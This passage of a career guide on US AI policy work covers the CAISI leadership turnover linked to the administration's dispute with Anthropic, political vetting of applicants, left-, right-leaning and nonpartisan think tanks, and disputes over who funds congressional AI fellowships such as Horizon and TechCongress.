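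The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized that Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes the departure to ties to Anthropic and says Burns held the job for four days. The Commerce Department gave a milder account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that, by this account, Burns was still in the onboarding process when the department chose Fall. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. The accounts disagree about whether Burns had started the job, but the department's version does not rule out the Post's explanation.

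Anthropic had been in open conflict with the administration since February. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on access for every lawful purpose, and Trump said that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief. Many people with nothing against Anthropic would agree that elected leaders should make those decisions. On February 27 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before, according to Fox News. Anthropic sued, calling this retaliation that violated its right to free speech.

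The government still wanted Anthropic's help in some areas. Six days before the Daily Signal reported that Fall would replace Burns, Fortune's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported plans for a meeting about the company's new Mythos model. Mitchell noted that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos.

None of these reports mentions any objection to Burns's party or donations. The problem was Burns's employer, Anthropic, and a Republican who came straight from there would probably have met the same resistance. The department could have argued that Burns had a conflict of interest, since CAISI tests Anthropic's models, but it didn't. Burns joined Anthropic in December 2024, more than a year before the dispute became public, and could hardly have planned for it.

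Burns's work at Anthropic was listed on a public LinkedIn profile, so the Commerce Department could easily have known about it. If the Post's account is right, the department's approval did not mean the White House had approved. Before resigning from their current job or moving to Washington, people offered a senior job should ask whether the White House has approved the offer.

Fall looked like a safer choice, having run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. But Fall resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, although the department's April statement had simply called Fall the next director. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, became acting director,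 and the department expected to name a permanent one within weeks.

CAISI still had no permanent director in early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then it had a new name that included "Super Intelligence," and its officials had been told to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that the White House will tone down the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Applicants for its civil service jobs may also face more political vetting.

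### The 2025 dismissals

In its last 18 months, the Biden administration recruited more than 200 AI specialists to work across the government. Most of them soon left or lost their jobs under Trump. Angelica Quirarte, a former official who helped hire about 250, estimated in April 2025 that about a tenth remained (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*). This is one person's estimate, and the departures presumably include people who chose to leave, as Quirarte did after 23 days.

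Many of the cuts depended on the type of job rather than on whether someone had supported Biden. The Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, fired thousands of employees who were on probation or had fixed-term appointments. New hires start on probation, when they are easier to dismiss, so anyone who had joined in Biden's last year was at risk whatever their politics. Others lost their jobs when Musk's team took over the US Digital Service and closed 18F, an office that built online services for other agencies. The administration was also trying to recruit AI talent, and in April 2025 it told agencies to look for people who had built and used AI systems.

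The National Security Council advises the president on foreign policy and defense. In January 2025, incoming Trump officials asked its career staff how they had voted, whom they had donated to and what they had posted online, according to ABC News' *Incoming Trump team questioning civil servants at NSC about their loyalty*. Most were specialists on loan from other agencies. A transition official called it "entirely appropriate" to seek people who shared the president's vision. That argument is stronger at the council than in most of the government because its staff work closely with the president. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, replied that Biden had inherited most of the council's staff from Trump in 2021 and that they had been "really good."

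Trump appointees were not safe from dismissal either. In April 2025 the personnel office fired at least three senior National Security Council officials, including David Feith, the senior director for technology and national security. Lee, Madhani and Miller (2025) reported in *Trump fires NSC officials day after far-right activist Laura Loomer raises concerns* that Loomer had urged Trump the day before to remove staff she considered disloyal. She thought the council had too many traditional foreign-policy hawks and people who weren't committed enough to Trump's movement, a complaint that a record of only Republican jobs and donations would not have addressed.

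An applicant can reduce the first kind of risk by asking whether a job is permanent and how long probation lasts. The second kind depends more on how close the job is to the president.

### Old posts and office rules

Old posts can cause trouble even for people who don't work in government. In March 2026 Anthropic named Sarah Heck, who had worked on the National Security Council under Obama, as its head of public policy. Conservatives including Katie Miller, the wife of senior White House adviser Stephen Miller, criticized the choice. Fox News drew attention to a 2020 post in which Heck shared an article by Larry Hogan, then Maryland's Republican governor, with the hashtag #DumpTrump. The post's praise for a Republican did little to help her with critics who were looking for evidence that Anthropic was partisan.

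Fox also listed Anthropic staff who had worked for Democrats and several who had worked for Republicans. It mentioned a 2018 Facebook post in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Trump a threat to the rule of law. Amodei had since deleted the post.

The post on donations suggests that the personnel office cares less about old statements than about donations, partly because statements are harder to find. The quiz subtracts half a point for an anti-Trump remark that someone could dig up and a full point for one that is very easy to find, such as a quotation in a newspaper.

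In Congress, the rules on posting depend on the office. Neither the House nor the Senate has a general policy on staff members' personal accounts, according to Roll Call's *Influencer or Hill staffer*. Beverly Hart, who worked for House Democrats for five years, started posting videos about the job only after deciding to leave. She thought posting earlier might have hurt her career. She advises aides who want to post to tell their office's communications team and to avoid naming their boss. Michael Suchecki of the Congressional Progressive Staff Association thinks aides should be able to keep a personal account separate from official work, as members of Congress do.

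An aide who works on AI is probably safest posting about technical topics, such as how a new model performs. Posting an opinion on a pending AI bill is riskier, even from a personal account, because reporters and lobbyists may take it as a hint about what the member will do.

### Checking one's own record

It is better to do this before applying, when there is still time to correct mistakes and think about answers.

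1. Search the FEC database under every name, city and employer since the age of 18. For gifts through ActBlue, the list shows ActBlue as the recipient, so open each entry to see which campaign got the money. Check state records too, since donations to state candidates are also public.
2. If an entry is wrong, ask the campaign or committee that filed it to submit a correction. The original report will stay public, so keep a copy of the corrected one.
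3. Search old accounts for the names of presidents, party leaders and the member in question. Include reposts and hashtags. Deleting a post may stop a casual reader from finding it, but someone may already have a copy.
4. List past employers and look for recent disputes between them and the administration or the member. Repeat this shortly before accepting an offer, because a company's standing can change quickly.
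5. Ask a friend who works for the relevant party which items would bother them. People tend to worry about the wrong ones.

Applicants should bring up anything the office is likely to find and object to. For a partisan job, that usually includes a large or recent gift to the other party, a prominent post attacking the member or the president, and a job at a company in a public fight with either of them. A short, true explanation is best, such as "I gave to her because she had a serious plan for testing AI models, and I'd have given to a Republican with the same plan." Isaacman told Trump's team about the Democratic donations before the first nomination. The nomination still failed, but telling the team early made it harder for anyone to claim later that Isaacman had hidden the donations.

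Applicants don't need to volunteer everything. A $10 donation made in college is not worth bringing up in an interview for a technical civil service job, where donations shouldn't affect hiring. But if an interviewer asks about it, the applicant should not deny it, because lying would be a much stronger reason to reject them than the donation.

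## Choosing between left-leaning, right-leaning and nonpartisan think tanks

A researcher who joins a think tank takes on its reputation in addition to their own record. Congressional aides who have never read the researcher's papers may still know the employer's politics, and some will use that to decide whether to take a meeting. The employer also affects how freely the researcher can write.

Part of the variation among think tanks goes back to a dispute over whether they should try to influence votes in Congress. In *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*, Grossmann (2024) interviewed E. J. Fagan, a political scientist who wrote *The Thinkers*, a book on partisan think tanks. According to Fagan, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), then Washington's leading conservative think tank, published a book against subsidies for supersonic passenger jets about a week after Congress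 had voted on them. Two congressional staffers asked why it hadn't come out in time to affect the vote, and AEI's president replied that affecting the vote wasn't the aim. The staffers helped found the Heritage Foundation in 1973.

Heritage's staff work as a team, time their reports for legislative votes and lobby on those votes. AEI still resembles a university without students, where scholars choose their own topics and publish when they finish. Most think tanks founded since 1973 follow Heritage's model, so someone who wants to do research on their own topics and schedule should check which model a think tank follows before joining.

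### Right-leaning institutes

Heritage's work on AI is mostly about China, children's safety and the power of large technology companies. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which veterans of Trump's first administration founded in 2021, promotes the president's program, including American dominance in AI. Both write for Republican offices and political appointees, and people from both have joined Trump's second administration.

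Libertarian institutes, such as the Cato Institute and George Mason University's Mercatus Center, want few new rules for AI. They argue that existing law already covers most harms, that early rules protect big companies with plenty of lawyers, and that fifty sets of state rules would be even worse. Family-policy groups, such as the Institute for Family Studies, argue that chatbots are already hurting children and that states must stay free to act while Congress does not. Many libertarians therefore want federal law to preempt state AI rules, which the family groups oppose. A researcher who moved from one camp to the other might have to switch positions on preemption while still writing for the same Republican offices.

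AEI is harder to classify. Fagan told Grossmann in 2024 that people there no longer felt like Republican Party insiders, and that AEI had been hiring more academics and some Democrats. It may suit a conservative who wants academic freedom, but it is probably less useful than Heritage or AFPI to someone who wants an appointment from Trump.

### The Foundation for American Innovation

A conservative who worries about advanced AI would probably look first at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). It began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, later the Lincoln Network, and its leaders refounded it under its present name in 2023, according to its *About* page. Its offices are now next to the Capitol. The research topics of FAI's AI team include outside audits of AI companies, the risk that AI concentrates power in few hands, and finding and placing center-right AI talent, according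 to *FAI AI Team*, a listing from MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

Experts at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) sometimes oppose a Republican administration in public. In early 2026, two of them filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, arguing that any American company deserves a fair process before the government shuts it out of contracts. In the same quarter, their colleague Samuel Hammond praised the White House's AI framework as real progress. FAI's *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026) lists both the brief and Hammond's praise.

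Some of FAI's early money for this work came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In June 2023 it recommended a $552,500 grant for policy research and advocacy intended to improve AI safety. It later recommended another $423,500 for the same purpose, but called this an "exit grant," meaning that its support was ending. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, and its *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* (2024) dates the second one to July 2024. Neither funder's grant page gives a reason for the exit.

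Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, offered the closest thing to an explanation after the 2024 election. He wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures had indicated it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy." Someone asked which kinds but apparently got no answer. Muehlhauser added that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-center projects to other donors, and that good projects were scarcer than money.

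In the online discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which had lost Good Ventures funding, argued that Open Philanthropy was very hesitant to support anything associated with the American right, mainly to protect its reputation. One commenter replied, "This is false." Another pointed to a 2021 grant to a criminal justice center at the American Conservative Union, which runs the CPAC conference.

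That grant disproves the broadest version of the charge, but it came three years before the exit and had nothing to do with AI. Muehlhauser's account fits the timing better, but he didn't mention FAI, and the funders may have been unimpressed with the work. By October 2025, Good Ventures was willing to consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy projects, case by case. FAI now lists Coefficient Giving among its major supporters, though the list includes past donors and may reflect only the two old grants.

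FAI reported strong growth in staff and revenue in 2025, so the exit did it no lasting harm. But a researcher whose salary depended on the first grant would have had good reason to worry in the summer of 2024.

#### Its fellowship and Dean Ball

In 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation started a part-time AI fellowship for conservatives working in Washington. Now called the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, it lasts eight weeks and takes two or three hours in a typical week. Fellows attend talks on subjects such as chips, energy, defense and children's safety, go on a weekend retreat and write a short policy memo. They can receive $1,500 if their employer's ethics rules allow it. The speakers include a National Security Council official and the chief technology officer of Palantir, a defense software company.

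The program's earlier page, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*, lists 38 current and former fellows with their jobs. Fifteen worked in Congress, including three on the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, and others worked at Heritage, AFPI and the State Department. The list is a good guide to whom a fellow will meet. But many fellows presumably had these jobs before they applied, so it can't show whether the fellowship helps anyone get hired.

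Dean Ball's career shows how freely some people move between these institutions and government. Ball held posts at Mercatus and FAI at the same time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dean Ball*. He joined the White House science office in April 2025, played a large part in writing Trump's AI Action Plan, and returned to FAI in August, as MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI* reported. Ball told Lawfare that he took the job because he thought he could draft the plan well, and that carrying it out required skills he didn't have.

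Heritage made Ball a visiting fellow in March 2026. In July he joined OpenAI to lead a policy team and kept his position at FAI, according to Awesome Capital's *OpenAI taps Trump's former AI adviser* (2026). Ball already had a well-known newsletter, so few junior researchers could expect the same offers. His OpenAI job is also relevant to anyone reading his FAI papers from this period.

### Left-leaning institutes

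John Podesta, a former chief of staff to President Clinton, founded the Center for American Progress (CAP) in 2003 as a progressive counterpart to Heritage. On AI, CAP has urged federal agencies to use their existing powers to protect workers, consumers and civil rights. It writes for Democratic offices and for the next Democratic administration.

Data & Society and the AI Now Institute are further from the Democratic Party than the Center for American Progress (CAP) is. Data & Society studies how AI affects people at work and in their communities. AI Now argues that a handful of companies have too much power over AI, and its researchers are more willing than most Democrats to say that some systems shouldn't exist. CAP's staff usually look for rules that a Democratic president could carry out. A researcher who wants to criticize Democrats for being too close to the technology industry would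 probably have an easier time at AI Now.

Many researchers on the left also distrust the AI safety field. They argue that discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs are happening now, and that talk of a future catastrophe makes AI companies look more impressive and draws attention away from people they have already harmed. People in AI safety reply that a catastrophe that large deserves attention before it happens. The two groups can agree on testing, company liability and keeping state AI laws. But a Democrat who wants to write full-time about loss of control of AI might find more like-minded colleagues at FAI than at AI Now.

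During Biden's presidency, AI Now's leaders advised the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. That route is mostly closed under Trump, so staff who leave left-leaning institutes are now more likely to go to Democratic congressional offices, state governments, unions or universities.

### Centrist and security institutes

The Brookings Institution publishes on nearly every part of AI policy, from jobs to elections, and describes itself as nonpartisan. Albert (2025), in *Partisan Policy Networks*, argues that many research organizations have become party allies, but calls Brookings "a prime example" of those that still do responsible research. Many conservatives still see Brookings as left-leaning, and some interviewers for Republican jobs will probably share that view.

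Three other institutes concentrate on national security: the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They study military AI, chips and China, and their researchers have done much of the work on export controls. Their readers include officials at the Pentagon and the Commerce Department and staff on the congressional committees that oversee those departments. Researchers often move into those jobs. RAND studies similar topics as a government contractor.

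These institutes are nonpartisan, but their donors have their own priorities. Open Philanthropy has supported work at CNAS, CSET and RAND. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, and that several new Washington institutes had ties to effective altruism. Critics thought this money was pushing policymakers toward speculative dangers. Supporters could answer that few other donors would fund work on the subject.

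The AI safety groups don't all agree either. In mid-2026 Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed federal rules for the most advanced AI models in exchange for preempting many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups Matsakis had described, ran advertisements against Trahan. In *The Flood*, Leicht calls the group's strategy reasonable but thinks too many safety organizations have adopted the same one. Leicht liked the draft rules, and FAI has published his work. A researcher who thought the exchange worthwhile would have been unhappy writing those advertisements.

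An early job at a nonpartisan institute doesn't seem to rule out a later one on the right. *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, an advertisement from the AI policy research institute GovAI, lists Heritage and FAI among the places where GovAI's people have worked, along with CSIS, CSET, CNAS and RAND. It doesn't give numbers, so few of them may have gone to Heritage or FAI.

### How think tanks supply administrations

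Parties in many democracies control their own think tanks, which employ former ministers and advisers while the party is out of power. Fagan explained to Grossmann that American parties need the same service but depend on private institutes, whose donors often want to change the party. Heritage has prepared a plan for the government and a list of conservatives who could carry it out for every presidential election since 1980. Ronald Reagan gave the first plan to department heads, many of whom had written chapters of it.

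Trump's second term is the clearest recent case. According to Brookings' *Assessing President Trump's second-term staffing record* (2026), the outside groups AFPI, the Center for Renewing America and Heritage (through Project 2025) prepared for it between 2021 and 2024 and looked for loyal people, including veterans of the first term. Trump made 163 personnel announcements during the transition, compared with 72 during his first, and sent the Senate 289 nominations in the first quarter of 2025, more than six times as many as in early 2017.

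Moving quickly led to more withdrawn nominations. Trump withdrew 54 during the year, about 12 percent of the total, while Biden withdrew 14 in his first year. Brookings blames poor vetting by the White House personnel office. Its researchers are critical of Trump's approach, but their opinion doesn't affect the counts.

For an AI specialist who wants an appointment, it matters whether the people drawing up the lists know their work. A job at one of the preparing institutions helps but isn't essential. Ball got a White House job even though FAI was not among the three groups. Such ties can also be awkward for a while, as when Trump disavowed Project 2025 before drawing on it in office.

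### Whether the parties use the same research

Fagan studied four partisan think tanks: Heritage, AEI, CAP and the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. The data covered about 30,000 of their reports, their testimony to Congress, their lobbying and how often members of Congress cited them in speeches. Between 1973 and 2017, think tanks testified more often shortly before Congress became more polarized. The two trends matched so closely that Fagan doubts the obvious reading, that think tanks drove the polarization, because they can't have been the only cause. Subjects that the think tanks gave more attention also tended to be more polarized, except for foreign policy.

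*White Paper Trail*, a conservative review of Fagan's book in the Washington Free Beacon, objects that Fagan treats universities as neutral. According to the reviewer, universities had become hostile to conservative scholars, who went to think tanks because they had nowhere else to work.

Science and technology were among the subjects these four think tanks mostly ignored, and the parties were not very divided over them. Partisan institutes now work on AI. If Fagan is right about their effect, more of this work will tend to push the parties further apart. But the institutes may have taken up AI because the parties had already started to fight over it.

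The best evidence on what each side reads comes from *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, *Science*, 2025). It covers 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideology. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific research as those from Republican-controlled ones. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones.

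The two sides also cited different papers. Of the papers that committees cited at least twice, 31 percent were cited under both Democratic and Republican control, compared with the 59 percent the researchers would expect if party made no difference. For left- and right-leaning think tanks, the figures were 21 and 51 percent. The gap remained when the researchers compared documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair on the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute cited work on who gains and loses income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited work on lost jobs. Only one of the 62 papers cited in the pair appeared in both documents.

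These results don't prove that Republicans ignore evidence, because scientists are mostly Democrats and may study questions that interest Democrats more. Furnas and colleagues also left out centrist think tanks, so we can't tell from their figures whether both parties use Brookings or CNAS. Their data end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They counted citations to scientific papers, and nobody seems to have published a count of which think tanks each party cites on AI. Albert, who interviewed policy researchers in Washington, found that officials keep returning to institutes their own party trusts.

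A follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), is more useful to someone who wants readers in both parties. It found that only 6.7 percent of papers were cited by both sides, about half the share expected by chance. The overlap was also about half the expected level in economics, but only 20 to 25 percent of the expected level in computer science. When think-tank reports drew on research that both sides used, other policy documents cited them more often, by 65 percent for right-leaning think tanks and 26 percent for left-leaning ones.

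This is only a correlation, and better reports may use better sources. Still, an AI researcher could reasonably put the economic evidence first in a paper for both parties, since readers on either side are more likely to know some of it already.

### Judging an institution before joining

An applicant can do most of this in a weekend, and should do it before the final interview.

1. **Funders.** Read the institution's list of donors and its Form 990, the tax return that charities must make public. FAI's supporters include conservative foundations such as Bradley and Sarah Scaife, the more liberal Hewlett Foundation, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Ask which grant would pay the salary and when it ends.
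2. **Board.** Look up what the board members did in politics and which companies they work for. Check for a sister organization that lobbies, such as FAI Action, which FAI launched in March 2026. Ask whether researchers are expected to help it.
3. **Alumni.** Find the last ten people who left the AI team. If all of them went to one party's offices, a new researcher will probably have the same options. If most went to AI companies, that is worth knowing too.
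4. **Published positions.** Read everything the institution has published on one disputed question, such as preemption, and compare its factual claims with those of a neutral body. In the cases Fagan checked, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities never contradicted neutral experts, while Heritage and CAP usually did. An institute can take a side and still get its numbers right.
5. **Freedom to dissent.** FAI lets its staff disagree in public and generally takes no positions as an institution. Heritage has traditionally expected its staff to speak with one voice. Ask for the name of someone who recently published against the prevailing view, then ask that person what happened next.

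Work that annoyed both a friendly politician and a donor is useful evidence of a think tank's independence. FAI's brief in the Anthropic case opposed a Republican administration, but Anthropic is one of FAI's supporters, so the brief is better evidence of independence from the party than from donors.

A one-voice rule, under which all staff publicly argue for the institution's position, can help a researcher who agrees with that position on AI. A researcher who disagrees with it on the AI question they care about most is better off working elsewhere, even if they share the institution's party.

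## Fellowships that serve both parties, and disputes over who funds them

Experts who can't yet get a job with a member of Congress, or don't want to join a think tank, can apply for a fellowship. An outside organization trains and usually pays them, and they work in a congressional office, agency or think tank for a year or so. Many offices welcome the help. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says technical talent is scarce on Capitol Hill, "especially on the right." He says aides come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI.

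The programs described here work with both parties, so applicants don't need a history with either one. But a fellow in Congress still works for one party, and later employers may treat a year with a Republican senator as a Republican job. They may also ask who funded the fellowship.

### How an outside organization can pay

Congress and agencies have different rules on funding fellows, and press accounts have confused them. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (November 2025) both say that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress as well as in the executive branch.

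The law doesn't mention congressional offices. The definitions in Title 5 of the U.S. Code cover executive agencies, the courts, and some bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but it would be hard to call a senator's office an agency.

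Under the IPA, an agency can borrow someone from a university, a state or local government or a qualifying nonprofit for up to two years, and extend the assignment by two more. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* says the agency and the lender negotiate the cost, and the agency may pay all, some or none of it. An IPA assignment therefore doesn't always use private money to pay for public work. The borrowed person must have worked for the lender for at least 90 days, and may not take part in matters where the lender has a financial interest.

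OPM also tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on these assignments or to use the IPA for career changes. That guidance is in tension with fellowships that promise to launch careers in government. Anyone who hopes to stay at an agency would benefit from asking which legal authority the placement would use and how earlier fellows got permanent jobs there.

Each chamber's ethics rules determine whether outside organizations may pay for fellows in Congress. In the 1970s, a House commission concluded that private businesses should not pay for the House's official work. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. In one of its examples, a scientist may spend a year with the Science Committee while on a drug company's payroll, as long as she doesn't work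 on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

The Senate makes a similar exception but requires more paperwork. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, the supervising senator must publicly report who pays a fellow and how much when the fellow arrives, every quarter, and at the end of the fellowship. Fellows funded mainly by one company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interests.

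Much of the dispute over AI fellowships is about what counts as a funder's interest, which is hard to define. A drug company's profits clearly count. If a foundation's policy aims count too, a fellow paid by a foundation concerned about AI could not work on AI, and a scientific society's fellow might have to avoid science. If only financial interests count, a donor with strong views on AI law can pay for as many AI fellows as offices will accept.

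### Horizon and TechCongress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, while TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. Such fellowships are common, and the U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon alongside programs for geologists, veterans and specialists in aging.

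Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out Horizon's terms for 2027. Applicants answer written questions, interview, provide references, and complete a short paid work test. They don't need policy experience. Base pay is $78,000 for junior fellows, who can only work at think tanks, $130,000 for fellows, and at least $190,000 for senior fellows.

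Horizon's fellows train part-time from January to March, then decide which hosts to approach. Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews, and most get more than one offer. The host then directs their work. More than 90 percent of alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, which is a good reason to apply and also why critics think the program's influence outlasts the fellowships.

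TechCongress had placed 123 fellows over ten years by 2025, according to Christina You's *What I Learned From One Year Interning at TechCongress*. Its fellows are mostly engineers and data scientists, some from companies such as Google and Microsoft. They attend an orientation and meet congressional offices before matching with one.

You writes that TechCongress aims for "party parity" in each cohort, and in 2025 it came close. Seven of its 14 fellows went to Democratic members or committee staffs and six to Republican ones. The remaining fellow went to a House committee, but TechCongress did not say which party's staff the fellow joined.

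Horizon says it doesn't direct fellows to particular congressional offices. In 2025, the Washington Examiner reported that nine Horizon fellows were in Republican offices and six were in Democratic ones. Placements therefore lean slightly Republican, but the numbers are small, and fellows may not share the politics of the offices that host them.

More is public about Horizon's funding. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest was Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, with $11.8 million, or 39 percent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for other donors, so the filings don't show who gave it. TechCongress also relies on grants, and You helped write reports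 to its funders.

Fellows do the same kind of work as other aides. Joel Burke, a TechCongress fellow who worked for Republicans in both chambers, drafted amendments to the annual defense bill that became law. Lars Erik Schönander, who came from the Foundation for American Innovation, helped the Republican staff of the Senate Small Business Committee look for companies with risky foreign ties. Crystal Grant worked for Sen. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on racial bias in medical algorithms and on three bills that were never introduced. These fellows were clearly useful to the offices, although the ethics rules describe fellowships as mainly educational.

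### The case against Horizon

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows, according to Politico. By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's AI legislation, two of them Republicans. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Sen. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a license to build advanced AI.

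Critics objected that donors with policy aims were paying people who help write policy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement hid where the money came from. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobbying group using a separate foundation to put foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would protect the leading AI companies from competition.

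Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the program had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and included fellows who disagreed about them. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, denied that money was the motive and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller companies. A spokesperson for Sen. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, said the office's fellow always worked under senior aides.

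The critics' best evidence was a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks," but also that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. People who share that interest can still disagree about AI law, but a program that looks for it will probably attract a larger share of people who want AI rules than would be found in a random group of engineers.

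The Washington Examiner focused on export controls, which many effective altruists support. It found two Horizon profiles that mentioned the controls. One fellow had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that runs them. Both received offers to stay in government. Sen. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

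None of this shows that Horizon or its donors told any fellow what to write. National security conservatives had their own reasons to support export controls. Two of the TechCongress fellows placed in 2025 worked on export controls for Republican committee staff, which suggests that those committees wanted help with the subject from any source. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows' views on export controls and effective altruism varied widely, and some have published essays against overly burdensome AI rules. Horizon also said that its donors "span the ideological spectrum" and that hosts alone decide what fellows work on.

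If that is accurate, it answers the claim that donors give orders. But donors could also influence policy by deciding which kinds of experts get training, a salary and introductions. The nine-to-six split doesn't rule this out, because a donor who wanted to change AI law would want people in both parties' offices. A survey could compare new fellows' views on AI with those of other aides, but nobody seems to have published one.

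### Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan

In April 2026 the Examiner made a similar charge about the Biden White House, based on government records about staff from CSET, the Georgetown institute. CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Jason Matheny, its founding director, joined the White House in 2021 and used the IPA to bring in Ben Buchanan, a CSET colleague. Buchanan later helped design the limits on chip exports to China. Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had complained in 2024 that such arrangements let large AI companies influence policy "from the inside."

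Some details in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) weaken the charge. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers covered the White House work. The article links the export limits to Anthropic because Moskovitz was an early investor and the company urged the Trump administration in a 2025 letter to keep the limits. But Anthropic sent the letter about four years after Buchanan joined the White House, and a company can like a policy it did nothing to bring about. The Examiner itself says these ties don't prove that donors dictated anyone's views.

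Matheny hired a colleague from an institute that depended on one funder, and someone who thinks a small circle had too much say over AI policy could fairly object. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the IPA to hire AI experts.

### The billion-dollar figures

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, made a much broader accusation in November 2025. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion from effective altruist donors, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. The figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that worry about AI and estimated that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk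 that AI destroys humanity.

Sacks was wrong to call all of this "propaganda money," because studying a risk is different from running a publicity campaign. He also cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap could have many causes. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears these donors talk about.

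Open Philanthropy replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also poses "unprecedented risks," and that leaders across the political spectrum agree. It said it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. Sacks still had a reasonable point about independence, because when a few donors pay for many groups, an aide who hears the same argument from five of them may overestimate its support.

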